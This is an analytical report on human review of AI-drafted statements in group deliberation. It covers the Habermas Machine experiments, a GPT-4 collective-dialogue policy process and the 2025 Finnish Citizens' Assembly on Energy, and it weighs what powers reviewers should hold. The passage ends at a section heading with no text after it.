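# Human review of AI-drafted options and consensus statements in group deliberation

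## AI-drafted group statements and where human review fits

In group deliberation, people weigh a public question together and work towards a position they can share. It happens in citizens' assemblies (groups of residents chosen by lot), online consultations and local meetings. In recent years, researchers have tried using language models to draft texts for these groups. Participants write down what they think, and a model turns their contributions into a text for the group to discuss or vote on. Some designers add human review as a safeguard, in which a person reads the model's text before the group does and may approve, correct or reject it.

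Suppose a council asks fifty residents whether to close the high street to cars, and each submits a paragraph. A model uses these to write four candidate statements, each an attempt to express what the residents have in common. A facilitator reads the statements before anyone else does. Three of them open with air quality and leave the shopkeepers' worry about deliveries to a closing clause. That emphasis may be right, because most residents wrote about air, but the facilitator has only ten minutes to judge whether it is while the residents wait.

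The model in this case is an *AI mediator*, a language-model system that turns participants' contributions into text for the group to consider. Each of its four texts is a *draft* until the group sees or adopts it, and a text meant to express what members hold in common is a *group statement*. The facilitator is the *reviewer*, though a panel of residents could do the same job. She is looking for *slant*, which is wording, emphasis, order or omission that favours one side beyond what the fifty paragraphs justify. A draft that leans towards closing the street is fair if the residents leaned that way, so she cannot judge it without knowing what they wrote. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and a fluent text with ten minutes to read it makes this bias likely. The reviewer also holds *agenda power*, the influence over a decision that comes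 from choosing which options the group gets and how they are worded. The drafting step carries the same power, since the model could have produced four quite different statements from the same paragraphs.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. A team led from Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and a series of experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

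A round starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a small group, usually five people, has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words (the average was 65). The members never talk to one another. A language model with 70 billion parameters then writes 16 candidate group statements based on all the opinions. The team had fine-tuned the model on statements that earlier participants rated highly.

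The system uses a second, much smaller model to choose among the candidate statements. This reward model takes one member's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a score that estimates how much that member would agree with the candidate. The team trained it on participants' real rankings, which they broke into pairs and fitted with the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if a member's scores for statements *a* and *b* are *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that the member prefers *a* is e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)). A statement that scores one point higher than another therefore has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Scoring every candidate for every member gives a predicted ballot for each member.

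The system then simulates an election. It combines the predicted ballots using the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots, and outputs the winner. One advantage of this rule is that near-identical candidates do not split the vote. According to the web explainer *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the paper's supplement, the system repeats the whole process until it has four statements, each the winner among 16. By that count, it writes 64 candidate statements and discards 60 before anyone reads them.

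The participants then return to rate the four statements for agreement and quality of argument, and to rank them. The Schulze method again picks a winner, this time from the participants' own rankings. Each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement, and the system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning text to produce revised statements, which the group then ranks. Finally, each participant chooses between the initial winner and the revised winner. Participants in three cohorts chose the revised winner 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To check that people weren't just favouring whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which some of the second-round statements came from a version of the system that never received the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

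Participants had a real say over the statements they were shown. But in the procedure the paper describes, the statements went straight from the simulated election to the group, and no person screened them first. The team did screen the questions. It had a model generate 10,000 of them from 175 examples, reviewed them for safety, ethics, clarity and their potential to stimulate diverse discussion, and ended up with about 5,500.

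I think ranking and critique are only a partial review when members write their opinions in private. A participant who hasn't read the other opinions can tell when a statement leaves out her own point, but not when it leaves out someone else's. Someone who reads all the opinions alongside the drafts can notice both, but nobody had that job in the 2024 procedure.

### The comparison with human mediators

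The best-known 2024 result, that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, came from one of several experiments. It had 439 participants in 75 groups of six. The researchers randomly assigned one member of each group as mediator, trained that person to write effective group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred, worth up to roughly half of base pay. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. There was no critique phase with the human mediator.

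The paper rightly calls these mediators "nonprofessional", since they were motivated members of the public with some instruction. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still led in endorsement when the researchers controlled for length. The team collected its data between January and August 2023 using Chinchilla, a 2022 model, so the 56% is a poor guide to how today's models would perform.

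Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 outside raters to judge the machine's statements against those written by amateurs. The raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They found no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising, although the paper's own summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. A reviewer who treats clarity as evidence of fairness will therefore approve such drafts too easily.

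To check for slant, the team also converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and placed each on a line from "agree" to "disagree" with the question. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques moved the text towards the minority. This is good evidence that the statements did not simply favour the majority. It is weaker evidence that they included each side's important arguments, since a statement can lose one side's best argument and stay at the same point on the line.

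### Later tests of AI mediation

The good result for minorities involved only five opinions and may not hold for larger numbers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a case study with 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Contributors reported whether they saw their own view as a minority one. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The process included no simulated election or critiques, so the results don't refute the 2024 finding, but they do suggest that designers have to build in proportionate treatment of minorities.

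Other studies have tested AI systems that take part in a live conversation rather than draft statements. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. The benefits that participants notice seem smaller. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.5 with either of the two AI facilitation strategies tested. Ratings for feeling heard were 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one.

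*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares buyer-seller disputes with no mediator, an AI mediator and a human mediator. As in the 2024 experiment, the human mediators were crowdworkers, this time recruited through Prolific, so neither experiment shows how an AI mediator compares with a professional.

Another objection concerns the aim of consensus itself. Volpe's 2025 critique, summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with the free communication he cared about. Whether or not that reading of Habermas is right, a system that selects statements for predicted agreement will tend to exclude sentences that somebody dislikes, including many that record a real dispute. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) similarly concede in *Can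 AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

### Where a reviewer could stand

A reviewer could vet the question and the background material before the model drafts anything, as the 2024 team did with its questions. The platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its developers require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions, and some of its prompts to speakers reuse material that people have already vetted. They also see a use for AI-drafted agendas that experts would then check. Vetting material in advance catches loaded questions but doesn't show what the model will later do with the answers.

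Alternatively, the reviewer could step in after the candidates are written but before the simulated election. She would see all 64 candidates and, if the designers allowed it, the predicted ballots. Only at this stage could she notice that a good statement lost because the reward model misjudged a participant's preferences. This matters because the original system had no special mechanism to make its candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates, as Tessler and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper. They suggest showing the predictions to the participants themselves, who could correct them. Reviewing every candidate would take time, since 64 statements at the 2024 average length come to about 8,000 words for a single question, before the critiques have started.

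The facilitator in the high street case reviews the drafts one step later, after the election and before the group sees them. The 2026 paper suggests that a human facilitator at this point could have the machine generate drafts and edit them before sharing them. This is attractive because four drafts come to only about 500 words. But she can't notice a concern that is missing from all four unless she also reads the opinions, and whether that is feasible depends on the size of the group. Fifty opinions of 65 words each come to 3,250 words, which would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read, and she has only ten. A thousand opinions come to 65,000 words, the length of a book. Tessler and colleagues write in 2026 that at that scale it is already hard to tell whether a statement rests on opinions the model made up. One remedy they propose is to split a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten,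 draft a statement for each table, and then combine the statements in stages, so that people can inspect the text at every level.

When the facilitator reviews drafts before the group sees them, the residents can't tell whether she has rewritten or dropped any unless the organisers publish the originals. How much this should worry the residents depends on whether she may only comment on drafts or may also edit and reject them.

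She could instead check the revised statements after the critique round. By then she knows the members' objections and can see whether the new text addresses them. The drawback is that the first winning statement has already framed the discussion.

The remaining positions come after the group has seen the text. Participants could, for instance, flag any clause that misrepresents them for a facilitator to look at. They know best what they meant, though each can check only their own views. On the discussion platform in *BCause* (2025), human moderators can edit the AI-produced report and must approve its visualisations before it goes to policy makers. This review protects the policy makers from a bad summary, but it comes too late to change what the group discussed.

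### What a reviewer has to get right

The value of reviewing drafts before the group sees them depends on three questions. One is whether reviewers can detect slant at all, even when they have the participants' opinions to compare against. The *Habermas Machine* explainer reproduces a session on compulsory voting in which participants chose a statement proposing that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, though none of them had suggested this. One reviewer might have approved the proposal as a helpful compromise and another might have removed it as the machine's own idea, and I don't think either would have been obviously wrong.

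Human review also depends on whether reviewers check the drafts. A reviewer who could find a fault will miss it if she has stopped checking after twenty sound drafts.

The last question is whether the reviewer's own judgement biases the options the group sees. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed professional mediators, who described having to steer a mediation without formal authority, through persuasion, trust-building and communication. The parties can push back because the steering happens in front of them. A reviewer with the same habits, and the power to change or withhold a draft that nobody else has read, could move the group's decision without meeting resistance. Formal models of agenda power can show precisely how far she could move it.

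## What reviewers may do with a draft

A reviewer's agenda power depends on what the rules let her do. A facilitator who may only attach a note to a draft can't keep it from the residents, while one who may rewrite it can show them words that neither they nor the model produced. The table below lists five powers designers can choose from, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the reviewer should receive | What reaches the group | Who can overrule her |
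|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | The draft and the contributions | The draft unchanged, plus her note | Any member, by ignoring the note |
| Choose | All the candidates and the contributions | Some of the model's texts | The group, if it can call up the discarded candidates |
| Ask for a new draft | The draft, the contributions and earlier attempts | A different text by the model | The group, if it can see the first draft and her request |
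| Reject | The draft and the contributions | One text fewer, or none | The group or an appeal panel, if someone tells them about the rejection |
| Rewrite | The draft, the contributions and the discarded candidates | A text that is partly hers | The group, if it can restore the original |

### From comment to rewrite

In the high street case, a facilitator with the power to *comment* could add a note under the draft saying that many residents raised deliveries, which the draft covers in half a sentence. Residents read the draft and the objection together and can see if she is wrong, so this power does the least damage when used badly. Like the other four powers, it only works if she has the fifty paragraphs as well as the draft.

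A reviewer who may *choose* can't add her own words. Her influence depends on how many candidates she gets and how much they differ. She has almost nothing to decide when given four near-identical statements about air quality. She would have a great deal to decide if she, rather than the simulated election, chose among the Habermas Machine's 64 candidates.

*Asking for a new draft* can amount to rewriting it. A facilitator who can ask as often as she likes can continue until the model produces the sentence she had in mind, and her influence is hard to see because the model still does the writing. Designers could cap the number of requests and publish them. They could also let her name a fault ("several residents raised deliveries and the draft leaves them out") without letting her decide how to fix it.

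*Rejection* is stronger because it can leave the group with nothing to adopt. If the facilitator rejects one of four statements, the residents still have three, but if she rejects all four, the cars stay by default unless the organisers have planned a fallback. Rejection is also crude, because it discards an otherwise sound draft along with its one slanted clause.

*Rewriting* lets a reviewer do most of what the other powers allow, and more. She can delete a clause, move the mention of the shopkeepers to the first line, or soften "must" to "should". Small edits like these are the hardest for residents to notice. Marking them and keeping the original one click away would largely solve this with little effort.

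The order is only approximate, because choosing among 64 varied candidates may well change a decision more than rejecting one draft in four. A later section shows how much each power can change the result.

### How assemblies check text that people write

Citizens' assemblies faced this problem long before language models. Much of their text starts at small tables, where a facilitator or note-taker writes down what members say on a flip chart or shared screen. Members can see the notes as they are written and correct them at once. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study of 50 cases in 22 countries carried out with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes the facilitator's job as guiding the process without supplying content or directing outcomes. Some organisers go further and don't let staff write the text at all. The newDemocracy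 Foundation in Australia, for example, has members write their own report from a blank page.

Practitioners defend this slow work for reasons beyond accuracy. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the institute DemocracyNext, quotes a facilitator who called clustering ideas into themes "the heart of the process". On this view, members who sort and word their own ideas come to see the result as their own, and an accurate text written by somebody else would not have that effect.

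RegulationRoom, a Cornell University website where Americans discussed proposed federal regulations, is a closer precedent for reviewing drafts. For *The Magic Sauce*, Epstein and Leshed (2016) interviewed its moderators, who were mostly law students. New moderators sent their draft replies to instructors for discussion and approval. Once they had shown enough skill, they posted on their own and asked for help only with difficult comments. In one consultation on debt collection, the moderators posted 250 replies to 956 comments over 115 days, few enough to leave time for real discussion of a draft.

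Organisers who want to check an AI mediator's drafts less often over time, as the instructors did with these trainees, need evidence about its drafts on the kind of question they are about to ask. The instructors could ask a student why she had written something, and the student learned from the answer. A language model doesn't automatically apply a correction to later drafts, and one that drafts well on parking policy may not do so on abortion.

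Members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly could send the organisers' wording back for changes. In April 2017 the Assembly voted on what should happen to the Eighth Amendment, the clause of the constitution that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The organisers brought draft ballot papers, members objected to the wording and the options, and the papers changed before the vote. The members' votes decided the Assembly's recommendations, but any change to the constitution needed approval from parliament and then from voters in a referendum.

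The members could do this because they were in the room with the people who wrote the papers. Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) chaired a later Irish assembly, on biodiversity loss, and describes its organisation in *Reflections from the Chair*. The prime minister nominates the chair, and seconded civil servants run the administration. The organisers also streamed and recorded every session, so outsiders could see how the 99 members reached their recommendations. A reviewer who edits AI drafts alone leaves no such record unless someone sets up a way to keep one.

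At the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, a legal committee did part of the drafting, turning what the 150 members wanted into legal text. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", so they had to be in a form that could become law. The members voted on the proposals at the end, and their decision was final within the convention, although government and parliament later weakened many of the measures. The convention's weak point, which AI drafting shares, is that a member may not notice when a legal definition has narrowed the measure she proposed, even though she can easily tell whether the text is about that measure.

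Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, puts the check earlier. A random sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the issue with the help of a briefing paper, and answers again. The organisers write the paper, and an advisory group that includes people from opposing sides vets it for balance and accuracy. Participants have no say over the text, but they aren't asked to adopt it, since each answers the final questionnaire privately. The advisory group works because each side knows its own best arguments and has reason to complain if the paper leaves them out. It checks for balance between positions known in advance. But an AI draft has to be faithful to what the participants said, and advocates who haven't read the contributions can't judge that.

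### An AI process from start to finish

In the fullest early example of people checking AI-drafted policy, Konya, Schirch and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). They ran the process once for each topic. Each run involved 1,500 to 1,600 members of the US public, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

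It began with 250 to 300 people on Remesh, the online discussion platform where Konya works. They read about the issue, answered open questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so a statistical model estimated the missing votes. The team then ranked the answers by *bridging agreement*, the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. If *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of group *j* that agrees with answer *i*, its score is

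*b*<sub>i</sub> = min(*a*<sub>i1</sub>, *a*<sub>i2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>iN</sub>).

One answer about vaccine information had 55% agreement overall but only 46% among people under 34, so it could score no higher than 46%. The rule rewards answers that no group dislikes much.

GPT-4 summarised the top answers and drafted policy clauses from them, using two example clauses as a style guide. The pipeline then searched for the participant's answer that best supported each clause. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how strongly that answer implied the clause, and the pipeline multiplied this rating by the answer's bridging agreement to get a justification score. In the paper's example, a rating of 0.8 and an agreement of 0.6 give a score of 0.48.

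The human reviewers at this stage were facilitators, who typically received 30 to 40 clauses, each with its score and supporting answer, and kept between 7 and 15 that they considered diverse, coherent and well justified. Their power was to choose among the clauses, and they had far better information for doing so than a reviewer who gets only the draft.

The example clause tells the AI to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The participant's supporting answer mentioned neither links nor peer-reviewed studies. It asked the AI to stress the importance of consulting a professional, and it applied only when a user clearly intended to make a health decision. GPT-4 left out both that advice and that condition but still rated the match at 0.8. A facilitator who reads the clause alongside the answer can spot these changes in under a minute. They may have been harmless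 here, since advice to consult a professional has its own clause in the final vaccine guidelines, where it won 94% support.

The pairing shows the facilitators whether each clause has support, but it doesn't show them popular answers that the draft left out. To find those, they would have to go back to the ranked answers and compare them with the draft.

Experts could comment on the draft next. The facilitators recruited them through personal networks, collected their suggestions and made the changes themselves. Doctors pointed out that the medical policy referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, and one suggested a hierarchy with medical society guidelines at the top and opinion at the bottom. The facilitators added this as a clause, which got 64% support in the final vote, the second-lowest of any clause in the policy. The clause may still be a good one, since doctors may well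 know better than the public how to rank evidence. But a reader of the final policy couldn't tell that it came from an expert rather than from the first dialogue.

A second group of 250 to 300 people then commented on the policy and gave reasons for and against it. The facilitators edited the policy again and selected the reasons with the most agreement to accompany it. Finally, about 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole. Overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts, and it was at least 70% in every demographic group that Konya and colleagues measured.

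These figures are impressive for such divisive subjects, but they are weak evidence about the review step. The voters never saw the clauses that the facilitators had discarded, typically at least fifteen per run, so the result can't show whether the public would have preferred some of them. The vote also came after the last edit, so it measured how popular each clause was but gave voters no way to send one back. Finally, the voters didn't quite match the public that the team wanted to represent, since Hispanic people made up 7% of the sample and 19% of the census population.

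So experts and the public commented, while the facilitators chose and rewrote the clauses. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that biased or ignorant facilitators could harm the process's legitimacy. Their remedies include a detailed facilitation guide, oversight of the facilitators, extensive transparency and some careful automation. The first three seem sensible. Automating the choice of clauses would remove the facilitators' discretion, but it would give the same power to whoever designed the scoring rule.

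### What current guidance asks of reviewers

Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, so the 2023 results are weak evidence of how well a current system would draft. The division of labour remains more relevant, partly because newer guidance is less specific about who may do what.

Chwalisz and colleagues sort AI tools by whether they strengthen people's ability to deliberate or replace it. In their view, giving transcripts to a model and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said" replaces that ability. They prefer that a facilitator review a first-pass summary and the group then revise it. They accept that such a summary still does some of the participants' work, but think this can be acceptable if it increases reach or speed.

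The paper's example is a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each participant received a facilitator-reviewed summary in their own language. This is a good use of a machine draft, because without it many members would have had no common text to work from. But the number of languages makes the review harder, because translation can introduce slant and a facilitator who reads three of the languages can't check the other four. The paper's short account doesn't explain what the facilitators compared the summaries with, or what they did when they found a fault.

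This model protects members by returning the summary to them as a draft to rework. Even a facilitator with the power to rewrite it does limited harm if the group then examines and revises the text closely. Members lose that protection if they are tired or if the agenda leaves only five minutes for revision.

The OECD study treats AI as a support for skilled practitioners, not a replacement. Its most useful example for reviewers is Consult, a UK government tool that sorts consultation responses into themes, work that normally takes 25 analysts three months for a consultation with 30,000 responses. In 2025 the developers tested it on responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the OECD, the tool identified themes well and helped to reduce reviewer bias, but it struggled to identify missing themes, and the analysts wanted more control over particular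 steps. If the same is true for group statements, human reviewers should spend most of their time looking for what a draft leaves out, although this is the slowest kind of checking because they have to go back to the contributions.

The study's recommendations are more general. In the chapter *What can governments do?*, the OECD recommends countering overreliance on AI with training that goes beyond technical skills and encourages a critical approach. It also asks governments to be open about their use of AI and to give citizens a way to complain. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) adds in a policy brief that AI should not replace democratic judgment. Few would disagree, but these recommendations do not specify whether a facilitator with four drafts and ten minutes may change a sentence, or whom she has to tell. The OECD reports that most public bodies have adopted these tools ad hoc or through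 pilots, so for now each organiser settles such questions alone. This makes field tests like the Finnish Citizens' Assembly on Energy valuable.

At a minimum, guidance could require organisers to write down which of the five powers a reviewer holds, give her the contributions, and log every draft she changes or withholds. The case for a log predates AI drafting. In *Opening the black box*, Zubizarreta and Escobar (2024) discuss how to make facilitators' work visible so that others can support and scrutinise it. An edit to an AI draft is easier to record than a facilitator's facial expression, so organisers have little excuse for not logging it.

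### Whether the comparison with facilitators holds

Reviewing AI drafts can resemble a facilitator's usual work with a machine taking the notes, except that a facilitator who sat through the discussion knows what people said. She remembers, for example, that the shopkeeper agreed to compromise about weekday mornings and that the table went quiet when someone mentioned an accident. A reviewer who sees only the drafts knows none of this. In a process like the Habermas Machine, members write privately and never talk, so there is no discussion for a reviewer to hear.

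The objection is right about a single table but weaker for a whole assembly. Ninety-nine members at tables of eight fill about twelve tables, and each facilitator hears only one. Whoever merges the twelve sets of notes works largely from other people's summaries, much like the reviewer of an AI draft. The French lawyers also turned other people's ideas into text. Assemblies have long relied on editors who missed most of the conversation, and their main safeguard has been to send the text back to the people who took part.

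A reviewer of AI drafts has one advantage over a facilitator working from memory, because the contributions exist in writing. Memory is selective and nobody can check it afterwards, but the reviewer can search fifty paragraphs for "deliveries" and count the mentions. A reviewer can search spoken discussions in the same way if somebody records them, as facilitators did at a Belgian citizens' panel on AI, where software transcribed the recordings. If something prevents these checks, it is usually a lack of time or access, and organisers can provide both. A transcript is less useful for judging which remarks changed people's minds, and having attended the discussion helps with that.

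The best-placed reviewer is therefore probably a facilitator who took part in the discussion and also receives each draft with the contributions it is based on, as the facilitators did with the clauses in 2023. The drawback of her taking part is that she may have formed her own view of the high street by the end of the day.

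## The Finnish Citizens' Assembly on Energy as a field test

In January and February 2025, researchers in Finland ran a citizens' assembly whose facilitators came close to this description. The facilitators, whom the organisers called moderators, sat with their groups, typed up members' proposals and could compare them with an AI model's version. On one topic the moderators ran the model themselves, but the organisers did not let them or the members change its text. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* ("AI in support of citizens' deliberation"; Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, prints the prompts and reports surveys of members and moderators after every meeting.

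### Who took part and what the model did

The University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute invited 8,000 randomly selected adults. 186 volunteered, and 54 took part after the organisers had balanced the group by age, sex, education, region and type of housing. Even so, 47% of members had a higher-education qualification, against 35% of Finns, and only one member was 75 or older. They met twice online and for two weekends in Helsinki to write a statement for two ministries. The statement was to set out the key facts about Finland's energy system and recommend acceptable ways to steer households' energy use.

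The organisers used the paid Teams version of ChatGPT 4o. They had also considered Gemini, Llama, Mistral and two Finnish models, but ChatGPT was cheap, met their data-protection requirements and was easy to use during a meeting.

The researchers first had the AI summarise the government's medium-term climate plan for the members' background reading. The early summaries ran to about 300 words instead of the 700 to 1,000 requested, and covered the themes haphazardly. The researchers, who knew the subject, then rewrote the prompt, got several versions of about 500 words, picked one and added details of their own before any member read it.

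The model's other tasks used the members' own material. It merged their questions for experts, condensed their factual claims and sorted their draft recommendations under headings. This material came from a shared spreadsheet in which the moderators recorded each group's results, so the model did not receive anything a moderator left out.

### Three ways to question the experts

At the first meeting, held online, the small groups wrote as many questions about the energy system as they liked. The organisers combined them into one list and told the model to name the recurring themes, then write nine questions that best described what members needed to know. They chose nine to match the number of groups. The host put these questions to the experts.

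The groups did not use the model at the second meeting, which gave the organisers a comparison. For each topic, a group had to agree on one question and a reserve question, voting if necessary, and one member put the chosen question to the panel.

The assembly used the model again the next day, at the third meeting, in two set-ups. For energy poverty, the model again merged all the groups' questions into nine. For energy advice, each moderator had it condense their own group's questions to two. Of the five powers a reviewer might have, each group had only the power to choose, in this case which of the two questions to ask first and which to hold in reserve. It couldn't edit either question.

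Members and moderators rated the questions from 0 to 10 after each meeting.

| Meeting | Topics | Who wrote the questions | Usefulness, members | Diversity, members | Usefulness, moderators | Diversity, moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The energy system | The model, from all groups' questions | 7.90 | 7.04 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Second | Flexible electricity use; climate measures in housing | The groups | 5.59 | 7.69 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
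| Third | Energy poverty; energy advice | The model, from all groups' questions on poverty and from each group's own on advice | 4.43 | 5.87 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The members' usefulness ratings are poor evidence against the model, because they fell more at the second meeting, when the model wrote none of the questions. The ratings also varied more at that meeting, with a standard deviation of 3.50, compared with 1.49 at the first. Some groups may have disliked hearing other groups' questions, which had not been edited together.

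The diversity ratings are more informative. Members rated their own questions as the most diverse of the three sets and the model's questions at the third meeting as the least diverse. The moderators' diversity ratings fell from above 7 at both earlier meetings to 2.6 at the third. The moderators rated the model's questions at the first meeting and the groups' own questions at the second as equally useful, so they don't seem to have objected to AI drafting as such.

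In written comments after the third meeting, several members called the model's questions "too general", "similar" or vague, and a few found them too "nice". Yet on the scale from detailed to general, members rated these questions slightly less general than their own from the day before (5.87 against 6.76). Perhaps they disliked the questions for being bland, and "general" was the nearest word for it. The moderators' ratings on the same scale rose from 6.1 to 6.9, which does match the complaint.

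Jäske and colleagues offer two explanations for the members' growing dissatisfaction. One is that descriptive questions suited a first meeting about the whole energy system but were too abstract for narrower topics such as energy poverty. The other is that the first meeting benefited from novelty, and that the model's questions disappointed members once they had written their own. Both are plausible for the third meeting, but the second doesn't explain why members were already less satisfied with the questions they wrote themselves.

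The third meeting's ratings also cover both set-ups together, so nobody can tell how much of the 4.43 reflects the ban on editing and how much reflects the merged questions on energy poverty. The moderators' comments do point to energy advice as the main problem.

### What the model left out

The organisers, who had run several such assemblies and panels, noticed that the first set of merged questions left out critical ones that challenged an expert's main message, such as whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. The set also left out questions beginning with "why", which pressed the experts for reasons. The episode can't count as a successful review, because Jäske and colleagues don't say whether the organisers noticed before or after the host put the questions to the experts, and they don't report anyone restoring a lost question.

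Members gave the first meeting's questions their highest ratings for usefulness and clarity, and none mentioned AI in their written feedback. One moderator said the merged questions covered the discussion quite well, although they were somewhat more general than the originals. An organiser who relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that these questions needed no review.

The prompt probably explains part of the loss. If only one group asks about leaving the electricity exchange, its question isn't a recurring theme, so a model that follows the instructions will drop it. The prompt also described the members as ordinary citizens with no prior knowledge of energy policy, which may have encouraged introductory questions. The organisers could have told the model to keep any question that challenged an expert, but they didn't test such a prompt.

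The moderators reported that at the third meeting the model wrote the same questions on energy advice for almost every group, and that the experts' answers were rather one-sided as a result. This is not very surprising, since the groups had heard the same presentations and each moderator gave the model the same instructions. But separate groups are meant to notice different things. At the second meeting, the groups asked their own questions, and the experts told the organisers afterwards that they had been put in a tight spot.

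It was unfortunate that the questions on energy advice were soft, because Motiva, a state-owned company that promotes energy efficiency, stood to gain from the assembly's recommendation. Two of the three experts on the panel came from Motiva, which had also written the background material on the topic and had a seat on the steering group that set the assembly's task. The final statement recommends that Motiva continue to provide guidance on energy advice and receive adequate resources for it. This may well be good policy, and nothing in the evidence suggests that sharper questions would have changed it, but members had less chance to test the case for it.

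Members did notice the problem at the time. The moderators reported that members felt their very specific questions had gone unasked and wanted to reword the model's versions, but the organisers had ruled out editing.

The moderators accepted that the experts couldn't answer every original question, but they wanted more "human guidance", such as letting people select from the model's questions and add to them. Several asked for members to have the right to edit the model's summaries and groupings. One suggested running the same prompt several times on the same material and having a person choose the best and most diverse result. This would help with awkward wording, but probably less with omissions, since each run would follow the same instruction to look for recurring themes.

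Jäske and colleagues likewise recommend that members be able to choose or edit merged questions. The assembly never tried this, as its members either wrote the questions themselves or had to accept the model's wording. The recommendation is therefore based on the problems that arose when members could not edit. Members could freely edit the model's work only later, when they worked on the statement.

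### Editing the facts and recommendations

Between the third and fourth meetings, the organisers gave the model 27 factual claims that the groups had drafted. They told it to group similar claims and condense them to at most ten, and emailed the result to members. At the fourth meeting, held online, groups judged whether the facts were relevant, reliable and easy to understand, and edited them in light of other groups' comments. The members then voted, and the eight facts with the most votes went into the statement.

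There was too little time for this. Each moderator had to take notes in the spreadsheet, share a screen so that members could approve changes, and keep the discussion fair. When the day ended, moderators rated how finished the facts were at 3.6 out of 10, and members rated it at 4.72. One moderator reported that their group found imprecise and illogical wording in facts that other groups had finalised, and wanted another round in which a different group would check that each fact was true and made sense.

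A fact-check of the selected facts then found only one that needed correcting. This suggests that the facts were mostly accurate, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because members had already edited and voted on its text. It also doesn't test for slant, since eight true claims can still leave out something important. One of the eight "facts" includes the statement that consumers need impartial advice on energy-efficiency measures, which is closer to a recommendation. Jäske and colleagues don't publish the 27 original claims or the condensed version, so outsiders can't tell whether this statement came from the model or the members.

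Work on the recommendations went more smoothly. Members had drafted more than 120 across the four topics, and the organisers had the model sort each topic's drafts under headings without condensing them. Groups then rewrote and merged them over the second weekend in Helsinki, discussed the changes in joint sessions and voted on each recommendation. The final statement included 22 of the resulting texts, and the members approved it unanimously. Moderators and members also rated how finished the recommendations were. Over the weekend, the moderators' rating rose from 6.4 to 8.0 and the members' from 5.84 to 6.50.

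Moderators thought the sorting had made it easier to combine proposals and remove duplicates, although there was some concern that using AI had lost interesting details from the discussions. Some duplicates remained because the organisers processed one topic at a time. For example, support for smaller renovations appears under three of the four topics in the final statement.

The better result for the recommendations may not be due to the right to edit alone, because the AI also had a simpler task, and members had more time and met in person. Jäske and colleagues found text easier to edit face to face. AI drafting moves some of the work from writing to checking, so organisers should reserve time for checking before they estimate the hours saved. One moderator also raised the concern that members might write less carefully if they see their text as raw material for a model, though no member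 said this directly.

The available descriptions also differ on how much the model did. According to the final statement, members wrote all of it, and AI only condensed the questions to experts and grouped the preliminary facts and recommendations. The main text of the researchers' account says the model also condensed the facts, but the prompt printed in its appendix covers only the grouping. The account's summary, which ChatGPT wrote and the researchers checked and edited, says AI was used in drafting the statement. The slides from the public launch, University of Turku's *Kansalaisten ratkaisut energiapolitiikkaan* (2025), say members had the last word on the content. The votes support that claim, but members could have had the last word and still kept most of a sentence that the model wrote. A log of every version of each fact would show how often this happened.

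### The recovery in ratings

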